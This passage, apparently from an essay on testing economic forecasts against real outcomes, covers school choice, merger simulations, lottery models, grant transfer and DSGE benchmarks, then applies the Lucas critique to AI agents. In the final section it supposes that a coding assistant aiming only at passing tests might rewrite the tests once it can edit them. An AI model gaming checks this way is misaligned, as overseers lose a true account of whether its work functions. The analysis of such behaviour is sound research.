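A forecast with large errors can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans that the city had considered, including the old three zones, two at a time on each outcome in each neighborhood. Nobody knows how the rejected plans would have worked, so they checked the forecast rankings against those from the logit model refitted to 2014 choices, using the 2014 applicants.

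The pre-reform logit model differed from this standard in 5 percent of comparisons when it used the 2014 applicants and in 16 percent when it used the 2013 applicants. The rule of thumb differed in 32 percent when it used the 2013 applicants, and a coin toss would differ in half.

Some of the reversals were large. For K1 children in the Allston-Brighton neighborhood, the model with the old applicants put access to quality at 96 percent under the plan Boston adopted, which ranked third of the eight. The standard put it at 78 percent, ahead of only the old three zones. Pathak and Shi accept that Boston might have picked another plan if it had known who would apply.

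They take the logit model's lower number of reversals as a reason to prefer it to the rule of thumb. But the standard is also a logit model with the same variables, so the comparison favors the logit model. If both models are wrong in the same way about a plan the city never tried, the comparison cannot reveal the error.

### What publication in advance adds

A researcher with an ordinary held-out sample can estimate several models and report only the one that matches it. Even without opening the held-out data, the researcher may have heard roughly how the policy turned out, and this can influence the choice of model. Pathak and Shi wanted to rule out both possibilities.

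The applicant forecast involved many small decisions, such as how to treat program codes and when to trust a trend. A researcher who saw the logit model do worse than a rule of thumb for K2 could have revised a few of these decisions, each for a good reason, and reported a success. Because the forecast was already public, the failure stayed in the record.

Publishing the forecasts in advance also makes the later diagnosis more convincing. The logit model predicted well when given the actual applicants, using preference estimates the researchers had published in January 2014, so they could not have adjusted the estimates to get this result. The mixed logit results are less protected from such adjustment, because the researchers had committed in advance to that model's variables but not its estimates.

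The explanation of the errors, unlike the forecasts, was written after the results were known. Pathak and Shi themselves warned that nearly anything can look foreseeable in hindsight. They also conceded that another simple method might have done better than their rule of thumb. A reduced-form forecast based on past changes in families' lists was hardly possible, because the lists barely changed from 1988 to 2013.

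### When it pays to withhold data

In *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) worked out when withholding data helps by imagining a policymaker who rewards two modelers for fit. The policymaker has tested a school subsidy at one level and wants to know what doubling it would do, which the trial alone cannot show. The policymaker can also represent the economics profession, which rewards good fit too.

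In simplified form, each modeler explains a child's school attendance y by

y = βx + θs + u,

where s is the subsidy, x is some characteristic of the family and u is random. The modelers disagree about which characteristic matters. Each theory implies that θ equals β. As in Todd and Wolpin's study, this link lets a modeler learn about the subsidy from differences between families that have nothing to do with it.

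A modeler who has all the data can improve the fit by quietly dropping the link between β and θ and choosing them separately, since two free numbers always fit at least as well as one. But θ then becomes roughly the difference between the treated and untreated groups, adjusted for the size of the subsidy. The policymaker could have calculated that without the model, so the theory no longer contributes to the forecast. Penalizing complicated models does not solve this, because the penalty applies only to the final model and not to the search that led to it.

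The alternative is to withhold some outcomes and ask each modeler for a probability forecast of the trial's result. The policymaker pays each modeler according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so modelers maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. Suppose a modeler believes that an effect is 70 percent likely. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61, while reporting 90 percent gives −0.76 and reporting 50 percent gives −0.69. A modeler who trusts the original theory therefore has no reason to alter it to fit the available data. Once the policymaker has chosen between the models, both modelers get all the data and estimate again, so the final estimates lose no precision.

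Withholding data makes the choice between the models less reliable. Forecasts are imprecise if the modelers get too few observations, and the policymaker has little to test them against if too few are withheld. In Schorfheide and Wolpin's simulations, the best split showed the modelers only the 500 treated families or only the 500 untreated ones. With that split, the policymaker had about a 65 percent chance of picking the model that an honest analysis of all the data would favor. When the subsidy had a very large effect, this rose to nearly 100 percent, compared with about 85 percent at best if the modelers saw equal numbers from both groups.

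The test is harder when modelers see only untreated families, because they must derive the whole treatment effect from their theories. Any disagreement between the theories then shows up fully in the forecasts. If the modelers had seen half of each group, they would already know part of the effect, and both sides could build it into their forecasts.

The simulated policymaker did much better with withheld data than without, but the size of the gain depends on the assumptions. If the two theories are nearly the same, the policymaker's choice between them matters little. If the characteristic x varies little between families, the link between β and θ provides little information, so dropping it does little harm. Real structural models are also far more complicated than this equation.

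Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no actual policymaker who had withheld data in this way. In economic studies that hold out part of a trial, the researchers usually have all the data and choose what to set aside. The argument then applies only if they act as though they had never seen the held-out part, and readers have to trust that they did. The Boston forecasts appeared before families submitted their rankings, so the test of the logit model did not depend on such trust.

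## Airline mergers: simulated fares and actual fares

Once Pathak and Shi had predicted how Boston's families would rank schools, the city's assignment method determined who would get which place. An economist who forecasts air fares after a merger has to predict the behavior of both travelers, who choose flights partly by fare, and airlines, which set fares in response to travelers and to one another. A wrong forecast may therefore mean that the economist misjudged what travelers want or how airlines compete.

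Government agencies need such forecasts because they usually decide whether to allow a merger before it happens. *Merger simulation* is a method for producing them. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2013) traces its use in competition policy to two papers from 1994.

### From travelers' choices to a merged airline's fares

The economist first estimates travelers' demand, often with a variant of the logit model that McFadden's team used for San Francisco's trains. The estimates show how many passengers an airline loses when it raises its fare and how many of them switch to each rival.

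The second step is to assume how the airlines compete, which economists call their *conduct*. Under the standard assumption, *Bertrand competition*, each airline sets the fares that maximize its own profit, given its rivals' fares. The economist can then infer costs from observed fares, because

fare = cost of an extra passenger + markup,

and the demand estimates determine the most profitable markup.

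The third step is to hold demand and costs fixed, put the two airlines under one owner, and recalculate fares until no firm could gain by changing its own fares.

Suppose that A and B are the only airlines on a route. Each charges $100 and carries 100 passengers a day. If A raises its fare by $1, it loses two passengers, one of whom switches to B while the other stays at home. A's number of passengers is

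q(A) = 200 − 2p(A) + p(B),

where p(A) and p(B) are the fares, and B's is the same with the fares swapped. If $100 is A's best fare, a small increase should leave its profit unchanged. A $1 increase brings in about $100 more from A's passengers but loses two of them, so each must be worth $50 to A. The economist concludes that an extra passenger costs A $50.

After a merger, raising A's fare by $1 still leaves A's profit about the same, but the passenger who switches to B now earns the same owner $50. The merged firm's profit is highest when both fares are $125. It then earns $75 on each of 150 passengers, or $11,250 a day, compared with $10,000 for the two separate airlines.

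This forecast of a 25 percent increase depends on assumptions about both travelers and airlines. All four cases in the table fit the fares and passenger numbers from before the merger.

| Lost passengers who switch to the other airline | Conduct before the merger | Inferred cost per passenger | Predicted fare after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Bertrand competition | $50 | $125 |
| 1 in 4 | Bertrand competition | $50 | $108 |
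| 1 in 2 | Each airline counts half of the other's profit as its own | $33 | $117 |
| 1 in 2 | The airlines set fares as if they were one firm | $0 | $100 |

In the last case the merger doesn't change fares, because the airlines were already charging what a single owner would charge. Past fare changes could show how many passengers switch when fares change. Cost data would help determine whether the airlines were competing or setting fares together. For example, an assumption about their conduct can't be right if it implies that carrying a passenger costs nothing.

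### Were travelers or airlines the problem?

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, tested the method on five US airline mergers from the 1980s. The standard simulations did not generally forecast fares accurately.

To find out why, Peters added post-merger data and measured how much each factor contributed to the change in fares. In an earlier version covering six mergers, Peters (2003) found that the change in ownership could account for a large part of the actual change. Costs or conduct generally accounted for most of the rest, while new airlines and changes in demand typically had small effects. In the 2006 version, Peters concluded that differences between the airlines' actual and assumed conduct played an important role.

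This suggests that the simulations were mainly wrong about the airlines, but the estimates of travelers' preferences may also have been wrong. An economist calculates the markup from the demand estimates and attributes the rest of the fare to costs or conduct, so an error in the demand model can look like a change in either. Suppose that the merged airline in the example charged $108. An economist who believed that half of the lost passengers switch would infer that costs had fallen from $50 to about $17. But the same fare could result from unchanged costs if only a quarter of the lost passengers switch. In the 2003 version, Peters compared two demand models and found that estimates of switching, and therefore the simulated fares, depended heavily on the model.

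A more direct test keeps the demand model and changes only the assumptions about airlines. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, did this for the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, on routes that went from three competitors to two. They assumed Bertrand competition for one forecast. For the other, they trained a neural network on earlier data to learn how fares vary with market shares and distance, without specifying how airlines compete.

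| | Average change in fares | Median change in fares |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with Bertrand competition | +6.7% | +1.5% |
| Forecast with the neural network | +2.2% | +2.1% |
| Estimated actual effect | +2.9% | – |

The average Bertrand forecast is high because of a few routes with predicted increases of up to 40 percent. American and US Airways dominated these routes, and the third airline had very few passengers, so the merger seemed to create a near monopoly. Across all routes, the neural network reduced the mean squared error in fares from 366 to 67, so the typical error fell by more than half.

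Both forecasts used the same estimates of travelers' demand, so the improvement came from the airlines' side of the model. Some of it may have come from the neural network's more flexible relation between fares and costs rather than from its treatment of conduct. Chiang and colleagues isolated the effect of conduct in artificial markets where they knew demand exactly and firms partly coordinated their prices. Wrongly assuming Bertrand competition there gave a mean squared error of 15.2, compared with 0.24 for the neural network, so a price forecast can be poor even when it uses the correct preferences.

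Chiang and colleagues call the airline forecasts illustrative, because their model leaves out important features of the industry, such as how airlines choose their routes. They also made the forecasts long after the merger, when the outcome was known. They caution that a model based more on theory may be better if a merger would create a market very different from any in the data.

### What an unchanged fare can mean

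The "actual" effect of a merger is also an estimate, because nobody observes what fares would have been without it. *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses* (Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto, 2025) covers the American merger, Delta's merger with Northwest in 2008 and United's with Continental in 2010. The average fare fell from $228 to $226 on routes where both merging airlines had flown nonstop, and rose from $186 to $196 on comparison routes.

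Aryal and colleagues repeated a 2019 analysis by Dennis Carlton and colleagues that has been influential in court, and found that the mergers lowered fares by 4 to 7.5 percent. This result assumes that fares on both groups of routes would otherwise have followed the same trend, but the trends seem to have differed even before the mergers. When Aryal and colleagues compared changes in fares instead of their levels, they found almost no effect. The choice of comparison therefore matters about as much as the choice between Chiang and colleagues' two forecasts, whose averages differ by 4.5 percentage points.

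Aryal and colleagues also made a baseline forecast for mergers without a model of preferences. They used routes where the number of nonstop airlines had changed before the mergers, and found that fares rose by 2.9 to 6.2 percent when the number fell from two to one. This forecast leaves out any cost savings from combining two airlines.

The simulations could include cost savings from a merger. Simulated fares fell by 2.9 to 5.1 percent under Bertrand competition with the largest savings considered, in which the merged airline adopts the lower of the two airlines' costs. If actual fares barely changed, either the savings were smaller than that or the remaining airlines coordinated more closely, so passengers did not benefit. An airline that defends a merger by claiming large savings would then have to explain why fares did not fall.

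Gayle and Le (2015), in *Measuring Merger Cost Effects*, concluded that the Delta and United mergers did reduce the cost of carrying an extra passenger. This favors the explanation that closer coordination offset the savings. However, they inferred the savings from a structural model rather than from cost data, so their result depends on how well that model describes the airlines.

### A large merger of painkiller makers

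Small price changes make it hard to tell a good forecast from a bad one. A 2009 merger in Sweden gave a clearer test. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought AstraZeneca Tika (AZT), its only competitor in over-the-counter paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US). Björnerstedt and Verboven had simulated the merger for Sweden's competition authority during its investigation, so they had specified their method before anyone knew the outcome.

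Björnerstedt and Verboven tried two models of demand. One assumed that a buyer takes a single unit of the preferred product, and the other that a buyer spends a fixed share of income on it. With Bertrand competition and no cost savings, the first model predicted that paracetamol prices would rise by 13 percent, and the second predicted 34 percent. The researchers preferred the second, partly because it implied a markup of 49 percent of the price, roughly in line with the companies' own cost figures, while the first implied only 16 percent.

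The authority allowed the merger. It expected new competitors once Sweden ended its state pharmacy monopoly, and it wrote that the simulations showed no significant price increases. The simulations showed this only under the assumption that the merger would bring large cost savings.

The price of paracetamol per tablet jumped within a month. The medicines regulator had required smaller packs, and the merged firm cut them from 30 tablets to 20 but barely lowered the pack price. One of its best-selling packs fell from 41.5 to 38.5 kronor, which raised the price per tablet by 39 percent.

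| Products | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
|---|---|---|
| All paracetamol | +34% | +42% |
| AZT | +21% | +43% |
| GSK | +60% | +46% |
| Ibuprofen (competitors) | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Aspirin (competitors) | +0.8% | +11% |

In their 2016 version, Björnerstedt and Verboven put the merging firms' price increase at 40 percent. The forecast for paracetamol as a whole was good, especially since other things also changed in 2009. It fell between the two measures of the actual increase, which was 42 percent relative to ibuprofen prices and 29 percent relative to aspirin prices.

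The forecasts for the separate firms were much worse, and their errors partly cancelled in the average. In this kind of logit model, a firm under Bertrand competition earns the same markup on all its products. GSK had the smaller markup before the merger, so the model predicted a larger rise in its prices. Björnerstedt and Verboven acknowledge that this pattern comes from the mathematical form of the model and may not be realistic. The error could therefore come from how the model describes buyers as well as from how it assumes firms compete.

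The large increase in aspirin prices might suggest that competitors were coordinating with the merged firm. Björnerstedt and Verboven had also simulated a market in which every firm, before and after the merger, counts 75 percent of its rivals' profits as its own. This assumption raised the aspirin forecast to only 3 percent and lowered the paracetamol forecast to 28 percent, further from the actual figure. Aspirin makers also had to sell smaller packs, which may explain some of their price increase.

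Higher aspirin prices gave buyers less reason to switch from paracetamol to aspirin. Paracetamol lost 3.3 percentage points of market share instead of the predicted 7.1. Aspirin lost 1.6 points, although the model had predicted a gain of 3.3.

### The dispute over past mergers

In 2010, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke criticized research on industries for relying on simulations "without a clear foundation in experience". Pathak and Shi quote this criticism, and their Boston study was partly meant to answer it. Angrist and Pischke wanted, at a minimum, evidence that simulations predict reasonably well. They recommended studying mergers the way economists study training programs or school subsidies, by comparing outcomes with and without them.

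In *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, Nevo and Whinston (2010) replied that credible research can take many forms and that structural models have important advantages for some questions. They accepted that comparisons can measure a past merger's effects, but argued that simulation is most useful when an agency reviewing a new merger has no similar case to learn from.

The Swedish painkiller merger shows why past mergers can be a poor guide to a new one. In 2008, Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken studied five mergers of consumer brands and found price increases of roughly 3 to 7 percent. A Swedish official who relied on those cases would have greatly underestimated the increase, because the merging firms in Sweden had no other competitor in their part of the market. Completed mergers are also a selected group, since agencies try to block the most harmful ones. Ashenfelter and Hosken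 argued that blocked mergers might have raised prices by more.

Even mergers in similar industries produce very different results. NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices* describes a study of 50 mergers in which prices fell by at least 2.3 percent in one-quarter of cases and rose by at least 5.3 percent in another quarter. To use these results to predict the effect of a new merger, an agency would have to decide which of the past mergers resemble it. Nevo points out in *Merger Simulation Research* that a measurement becomes a model once someone uses it to predict the effects of future mergers.

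None of this shows that simulations are accurate, and both sides agreed that economists should check more of them against actual mergers. *Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) reports that the use of simulations in European merger cases has declined since the late 2010s.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and actual price changes for 101 mergers in consumer goods in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than occurred. But they identified the mergers with large price changes better than two simpler methods did: a quick approximation of the merger's effect and the presumptions that antitrust agencies apply to concentrated markets.

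These results support using simulations more for choosing which mergers to investigate than for calculating how much prices will rise. The simulations may have predicted excessive price increases because they understated cost savings, made wrong assumptions about airlines' conduct, or misestimated demand. Selection could also explain part of the overprediction, because if agencies block mergers when they have other evidence of harm, the completed mergers will tend to be those for which a simulation overstates the danger.

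## Preference models against flexible learning algorithms in new settings

Chiang and colleagues' neural network replaced only the assumption about how airlines compete and kept the model of travelers' preferences. Most of the tests so far compare a preference model with a simple baseline, such as last year's behavior or a rule of thumb. A machine-learning algorithm is harder to beat because it can fit almost any pattern in the data, including patterns no economist has thought of. If it also predicts better than a preference model in new settings, forecasters gain little by estimating what people want.

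In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on how people value lotteries, which economists have studied for decades.

### How to measure whether a model travels

Researchers usually train and test an algorithm on different parts of the same data set, so the test cases resemble the ones it was trained on. Andrews and colleagues instead fitted each model to one *domain*, a data set with its own people and situations, and tested it on another. A model's *transfer error* is its average error in the new domain.

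Some domains are harder to predict than others because people's answers vary more. The *normalized transfer error* allows for this by comparing the model with the best that any method could have done with data from the new domain:

normalized transfer error = (error of the model fitted elsewhere) / (smallest error of any method fitted to the new domain).

A value of 1 means the model predicts no worse for never having been fitted to the new domain. *Transfer deterioration* uses a different denominator, the error of the same model after refitting it to the new domain.

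Suppose a model fitted in another setting misses by $6 on average. It would miss by $5 after refitting, and the best method would miss by $4. The normalized transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Transfer deterioration measures how much new data would help, but a model that is equally bad everywhere also gets a perfect score of 1.

The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. Each participant stated the certain sum that was worth as much to them as a lottery with two possible prizes. One of the preference models was *expected utility*, which weights the utility of each prize by its probability. The other was *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people also distort the probabilities. A prize with probability p gets the weight

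w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10 percent chance gets a weight of 25 percent. Someone who values every extra dollar equally would then treat a 10 percent chance of $100 as worth $25 instead of $10.

One of the two learning algorithms was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, to sort lotteries into groups, and predicts one value for each group. The other, kernel regression, predicts a lottery's value mainly from the values of similar lotteries.

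### New lotteries were the problem, not new people

For predictions within a single group of participants, both algorithms were more accurate than both preference models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 6 percent larger than the forest's, while expected utility's was 21 percent larger.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 possible pairs.

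| | Average error within a group (forest = 1) | Normalized transfer error, 5th percentile | Normalized transfer error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The range between the two percentiles is a *forecast interval* for the error in a group not yet studied. It contains the errors for 90 percent of the observed pairs, but it is guaranteed to contain the error for a new group with a probability of at least only 81 percent. That guarantee requires all groups to be random draws from the same population. When the researchers relaxed this assumption and compared the worst case for each method, prospect theory still had the lower upper limit on error.

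In the easiest cases, the forest transferred as well as prospect theory. Its worst cases were much worse than prospect theory's, mainly when the lotteries changed. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries, and in 29 of them participants valued the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only these 30 groups, all methods had nearly the same range of transfer error, although some differences remained in the normalized error.

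They illustrate this with an example in which the only data are from a participant who values a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted to this answer predicts $3 for every lottery, while expected utility fits the answer with a particular degree of risk aversion. If a participant elsewhere values the same lottery at $4, both methods miss by $1. The predictions differ for a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. Expected utility predicts a value just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

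Much of the forest's poor performance may come from a few narrow data sets. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. The forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory when the training data came from one of these groups, but only 1.4 times on average otherwise. These cases make up 7 percent of all pairs, enough to produce the high 95th percentile on their own. The gap between the methods also narrowed when they were trained on three groups instead of one. Theory therefore helped most when the training data varied little.

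Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, and *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) both describe later versions of the paper in which the finding still holds. The shipping study uses the same distinction to compare machine learning with engineering models of fuel use, testing them on a later year and on data outside the range they were fitted to.

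A new lottery is a simpler change than a new policy, though, because nobody in these experiments had to guess what a government would do next, and the researchers knew exactly which choices people faced. Andrews and colleagues point out that reforms such as San Francisco's rail system and Boston's school choice plan do not fit their main assumption, because the period after a reform is not a random draw from the same population as the period before. Researchers could still use the method on a large collection of reforms, each with data from before and after.

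### A good fit can hide a weak theory

Prospect theory's success within a group is weak evidence that people distort probabilities in the way it describes. Liang, who also co-wrote the lottery study, reports a score for how much the theory rules out. The score is 0 for a model that can fit any pattern of values, and 1 for a model that fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. For lotteries with two prizes, prospect theory scores 0.28, so it would have fitted many patterns that people do not show. Its success with new lotteries is better evidence, because its parameters were already fixed.

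Preference models can also fail on new questions. Liang describes a 2019 experiment in which she and Drew Fudenberg tested a standard model of how people play a game for the first time. The model assumes that a player chooses the best response to an opponent who picks moves at random. It predicted behavior in earlier laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognize games in which the model was likely to fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted people's choices in these games poorly, even though the choices followed consistent patterns. The earlier games may have shared some feature that made the model look better than it was.

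The small margin in the lottery study is not typical of all familiar settings either. Liang describes a game that people played repeatedly, where a leading model of how players learn achieved only about 30 percent of the possible improvement over a naive prediction. Researchers then used an algorithm to discover that players avoid repeating similar moves. Once they added this habit to the economic model, it predicted as well as the best algorithm. An algorithm can thus help improve a theory even if it is not the best tool for predicting behavior elsewhere.

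### From Mexico's school grants to Morocco's

In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (2019), Gechter, Samii and colleagues compared methods by the quality of the policy recommendations they produced. They imagined an official in Morocco who must decide which children to offer a grant for attending school, using the results of Mexico's PROGRESA trial and data on Moroccan families without grants. They then used a randomized trial in Morocco to work out how well each recommendation would have done.

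Grants are expensive because the government also pays for children who would have attended school anyway. The researchers valued a year of school at $1,000, and the grant for children aged 10 or over was $150 a year. For these children, a grant is worthwhile only if the enrollment rate without it is less than 85 percent of the rate with it. In Mexico, the program raised enrollment among 14-year-old boys from 60 to 74 percent, which meets this condition because 85 percent of 74 is 63. The grant doesn't meet it for 10-year-old boys, whose enrollment rose from 96 to 97 percent, because 85 percent of 97 is 82.

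They compared four methods:

- Plain extrapolation assumes that a grant has the same effect on Moroccan children as on Mexican children of the same age and sex.
- A *causal forest* is a random forest adapted to estimate effects. It also uses traits such as earlier schooling and the parents' education to predict which children respond.
- A flexible structural model uses Todd and Wolpin's substitution of income and wages for the grant, without a formula for what parents want.
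- A dynamic structural model, based on the one by Attanasio and colleagues, does specify such a formula and assumes that families plan ahead.

The score in the table is the gain in enrollment minus the cost of the grants, relative to plain extrapolation.

| Method | Children it would offer a grant | Score (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation by age and sex | 13% | 0 | – |
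| Dynamic structural model | 0.1% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Causal forest | 38% | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| Flexible structural model | 45% | −4.6 | 0.9 |
| Grants for everyone | 100% | −6.5 | 1.0 |

The dynamic model and plain extrapolation did best, with no clear difference between them. But the dynamic model did well by recommending grants for almost nobody. An official who rejected the program without using any data would have scored about the same. At this cost, grants were barely worthwhile for any group of children, so methods that recommended too many grants scored worse. The test could not show whether the dynamic model could identify the children who would respond most.

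The ranking also depends on the cost of the grants. If they were free, 97 percent of children would be offered one under plain extrapolation and 77 percent under the forest, but enrollment would be almost the same.

Gechter and colleagues suspect that the causal forest learned details peculiar to the Mexican program. The flexible structural model also failed, even though it included a theory of the family's choice. They attribute this failure to the model's statistical step, which was too sensitive to noise and exaggerated the grants' effects.

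The comparison does not isolate the value of a preference model, because the methods relied on data from different people. The structural models used data on Moroccan families without grants, while the other two methods used effects estimated in Mexico, so a structural model could do better just because its data were local. Gechter and colleagues called the results preliminary because they covered only one pair of countries, while the researchers had data from seven programs.

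Liang summarizes this study as finding that structural models produced better recommendations in new contexts than black-box methods (flexible algorithms that are hard to interpret). In the 2019 version, the dynamic model did do better than the causal forest, but the gap was small relative to the standard errors. Liang does not mention that the other structural model did worst of the four methods, or that plain extrapolation did as well as the best one.

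Local data can be useful without any model of preferences. Menzel (2023), in *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects Across Heterogeneous Sites*, combined trials of school grants at 640 sites in Mexico, Morocco, Indonesia, Kenya and Ecuador. The method predicts the grant's effect at a site from how attendance there varied with age, sex and income before the program. Differences between sites before the program helped predict differences in its effects. Menzel considers the approach most plausible when a program changes behavior only a little. It also requires trials of similar grants elsewhere, so a forecaster could not have used it before PROGRESA.

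### A benchmark the structural model cannot lose

The Lucas critique has a counterpart in machine learning. A *world model* is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, argues that a network fitted under one policy will predict badly under another, because the new policy takes the economy into conditions absent from the network's training data.

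Xu writes the economy's next state as

x(t+1) = G(x(t), π(x(t)), ε(t+1); θ),

where x is the state of the economy, π is the policy rule, ε is random shocks and θ contains preferences and technology. Someone who has learned G separately can replace π with a new rule and get the right forecast. A network that has learned only the combined effect of G and π cannot do this.

Xu adds that this works only for quantities such as the stock of machines. Next year's stock is what remains of this year's plus new investment, whatever the policy. But the amount firms invest depends on what they expect the government to do later, as in Lucas's tax credit example. G then changes with the rule, so the forecaster has to solve the structural model again.

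To measure the problem, Xu built a benchmark from eight DSGE models, the standard type of structural model for a whole economy. Each model generated data under one policy to train several learning algorithms, then generated data under a changed policy to test them.

The structural model therefore has a built-in advantage, because it generated the test data and would predict them perfectly. A real economy may differ from any model that economists write down. People in these artificial economies also understand the new policy from the start, which removes the learning period that Lucas thought nobody could forecast. The benchmark can show how badly an algorithm fails if the theory is right, but it doesn't test the theory itself.

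Even a nearly correct theory may not be enough. In one economy, Xu replaced the structural model with a linear approximation that is accurate near normal conditions. Under shocks five times the usual size, the approximation's error was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a basic neural network trained only on ordinary shocks.

### Learning from many policies

Xu also trained the algorithms on data from many policies and larger shocks, without increasing the amount of data. The table shows the errors under the changed policy for a simple linear equation and for a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. An error of 1 is about as large as a variable's usual variation.

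| Change in policy | Linear, one policy | Linear, many policies | Transformer, one policy | Transformer, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response of interest rates to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
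| Interest rates that also respond to the exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Algorithms trained on data from one policy failed badly in the first three cases but not in the last two. According to Xu, the first three changes move the economy to lasting new conditions, such as permanently higher unemployment, while the last two keep it close to conditions in the old data. As in Rudebusch's artificial economies, a policy change does not always make a fitted relation useless, even where Lucas's argument holds.

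The results only partly support Xu's view that more flexible algorithms fail worse. The transformer did much worse than the linear equation when government spending rose, but somewhat better when benefits rose or starting a firm became cheaper.

When trained on many policies, even the linear equation, which contains no preferences, predicted well in all five cases. However, the test policy fell within the range of the training policies, so the algorithms did not have to extrapolate. Xu proposes a stricter test that would leave a band of policies out of the training data, and another that would generate varied training data without a structural model. The second would show whether economic theory helps or whether any sufficiently varied data would do.

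More variety sometimes increased the transformer's error. In the economy where starting a firm became cheaper, the error under very large shocks rose from 3.9 to 5.2. In a model of the euro area with 230 variables, the error under a stricter monetary policy rose from 0.16 to 0.25, perhaps because the network was too small to learn so many conditions at once.

A forecaster with only one country's history cannot observe many policies, so Xu suggests using a structural model to generate the missing data for the learning algorithm. The algorithm then depends on the structural model exactly where there is no data to check it against. If the preferences in the model are wrong, the algorithm will learn the model's mistakes.

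Real data can correct some of these mistakes. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from a structural model and then on actual observations. In a test on financial option prices, the network predicted substantially better than either the structural model or a network without the economic training. The test used real prices, so this advantage was not built into it. But the second stage of training requires observations of the outcome, which do not exist for a policy that nobody has tried.

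Large language models could also draw on experience from many settings, since their training text describes human behavior in a huge variety of situations. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring the value of this experience by comparing a language model's predictions with those of economic models and algorithms fitted to samples of different sizes from the setting being studied. To use this comparison for responses to a new policy, researchers would also have to make sure that the language model's training text did not describe the outcome.

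## Predicting a trained AI system from the goal ascribed to it

Someone may also want to forecast the behavior of a language model, and the economic terms carry over fairly directly. Suppose a company's AI coding assistant can edit a program but not the tests that check whether the program works. Starting next month, the assistant will be able to edit both.

| Term | The coding assistant |
|---|---|
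| Regimes | Test files locked, then open |
| Reduced-form model | "It fixed the program in 98 of its last 100 tasks" |
| Preferences | Its goal, such as a program that works or tests that pass |
| Constraints | Its skill as a programmer and the files it may edit |
| Beliefs | Its picture of its situation, such as whether anyone will read its changes |

Either goal explains the 98 repairs, because fixing the program was the main way to make the tests pass. Once the test files can be edited, an assistant whose goal is a working program should keep fixing the program, while one whose goal is passing tests may rewrite the tests whenever the program is hard to fix.

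Researchers rarely connect the Lucas critique with the goals of AI systems, and more often raise it in work on systems that imitate people. *XChoice* (2026) cites it as a reason to check whether an AI system weighs the features of a choice as people do, not only whether it makes the same choices. A footnote in *General Social Agents* (2025) argues that language models standing in for people in simulations are less exposed to the critique than older simulations, because a language model can read about a new policy and work out a response.

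### Agents as systems that adapt

Lucas's argument depends on people changing their decision rules when the consequences of their actions change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the system's rule for what to do in each situation, like a household's rule for how much to save.

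Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and the mouse learns of this, it will go left and still get the cheese 70 percent of the time. If it doesn't learn of the change, it will keep going right and get the cheese 30 percent of the time.

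*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes these two cases as interventions before and after an agent selects its policy. In those terms, the forecasters whom Lucas criticized treated an announced tax change as if it came after households had settled on their spending rules. Machine-learning researchers often similarly assume that changing one causal mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, as Lucas said of θ.

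Lucas assumed that people adapt, but whether a trained system does is an open question. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say much the same about most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Such a system would generally change its policy only if someone retrained it. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually does not.

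If a system keeps its old decision rule after the world changes, a forecaster who reasons from its goal will wrongly predict that it adapts, and a reduced-form model may do better. Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to new rules described in a prompt without retraining.

### A coin that was always in the same place

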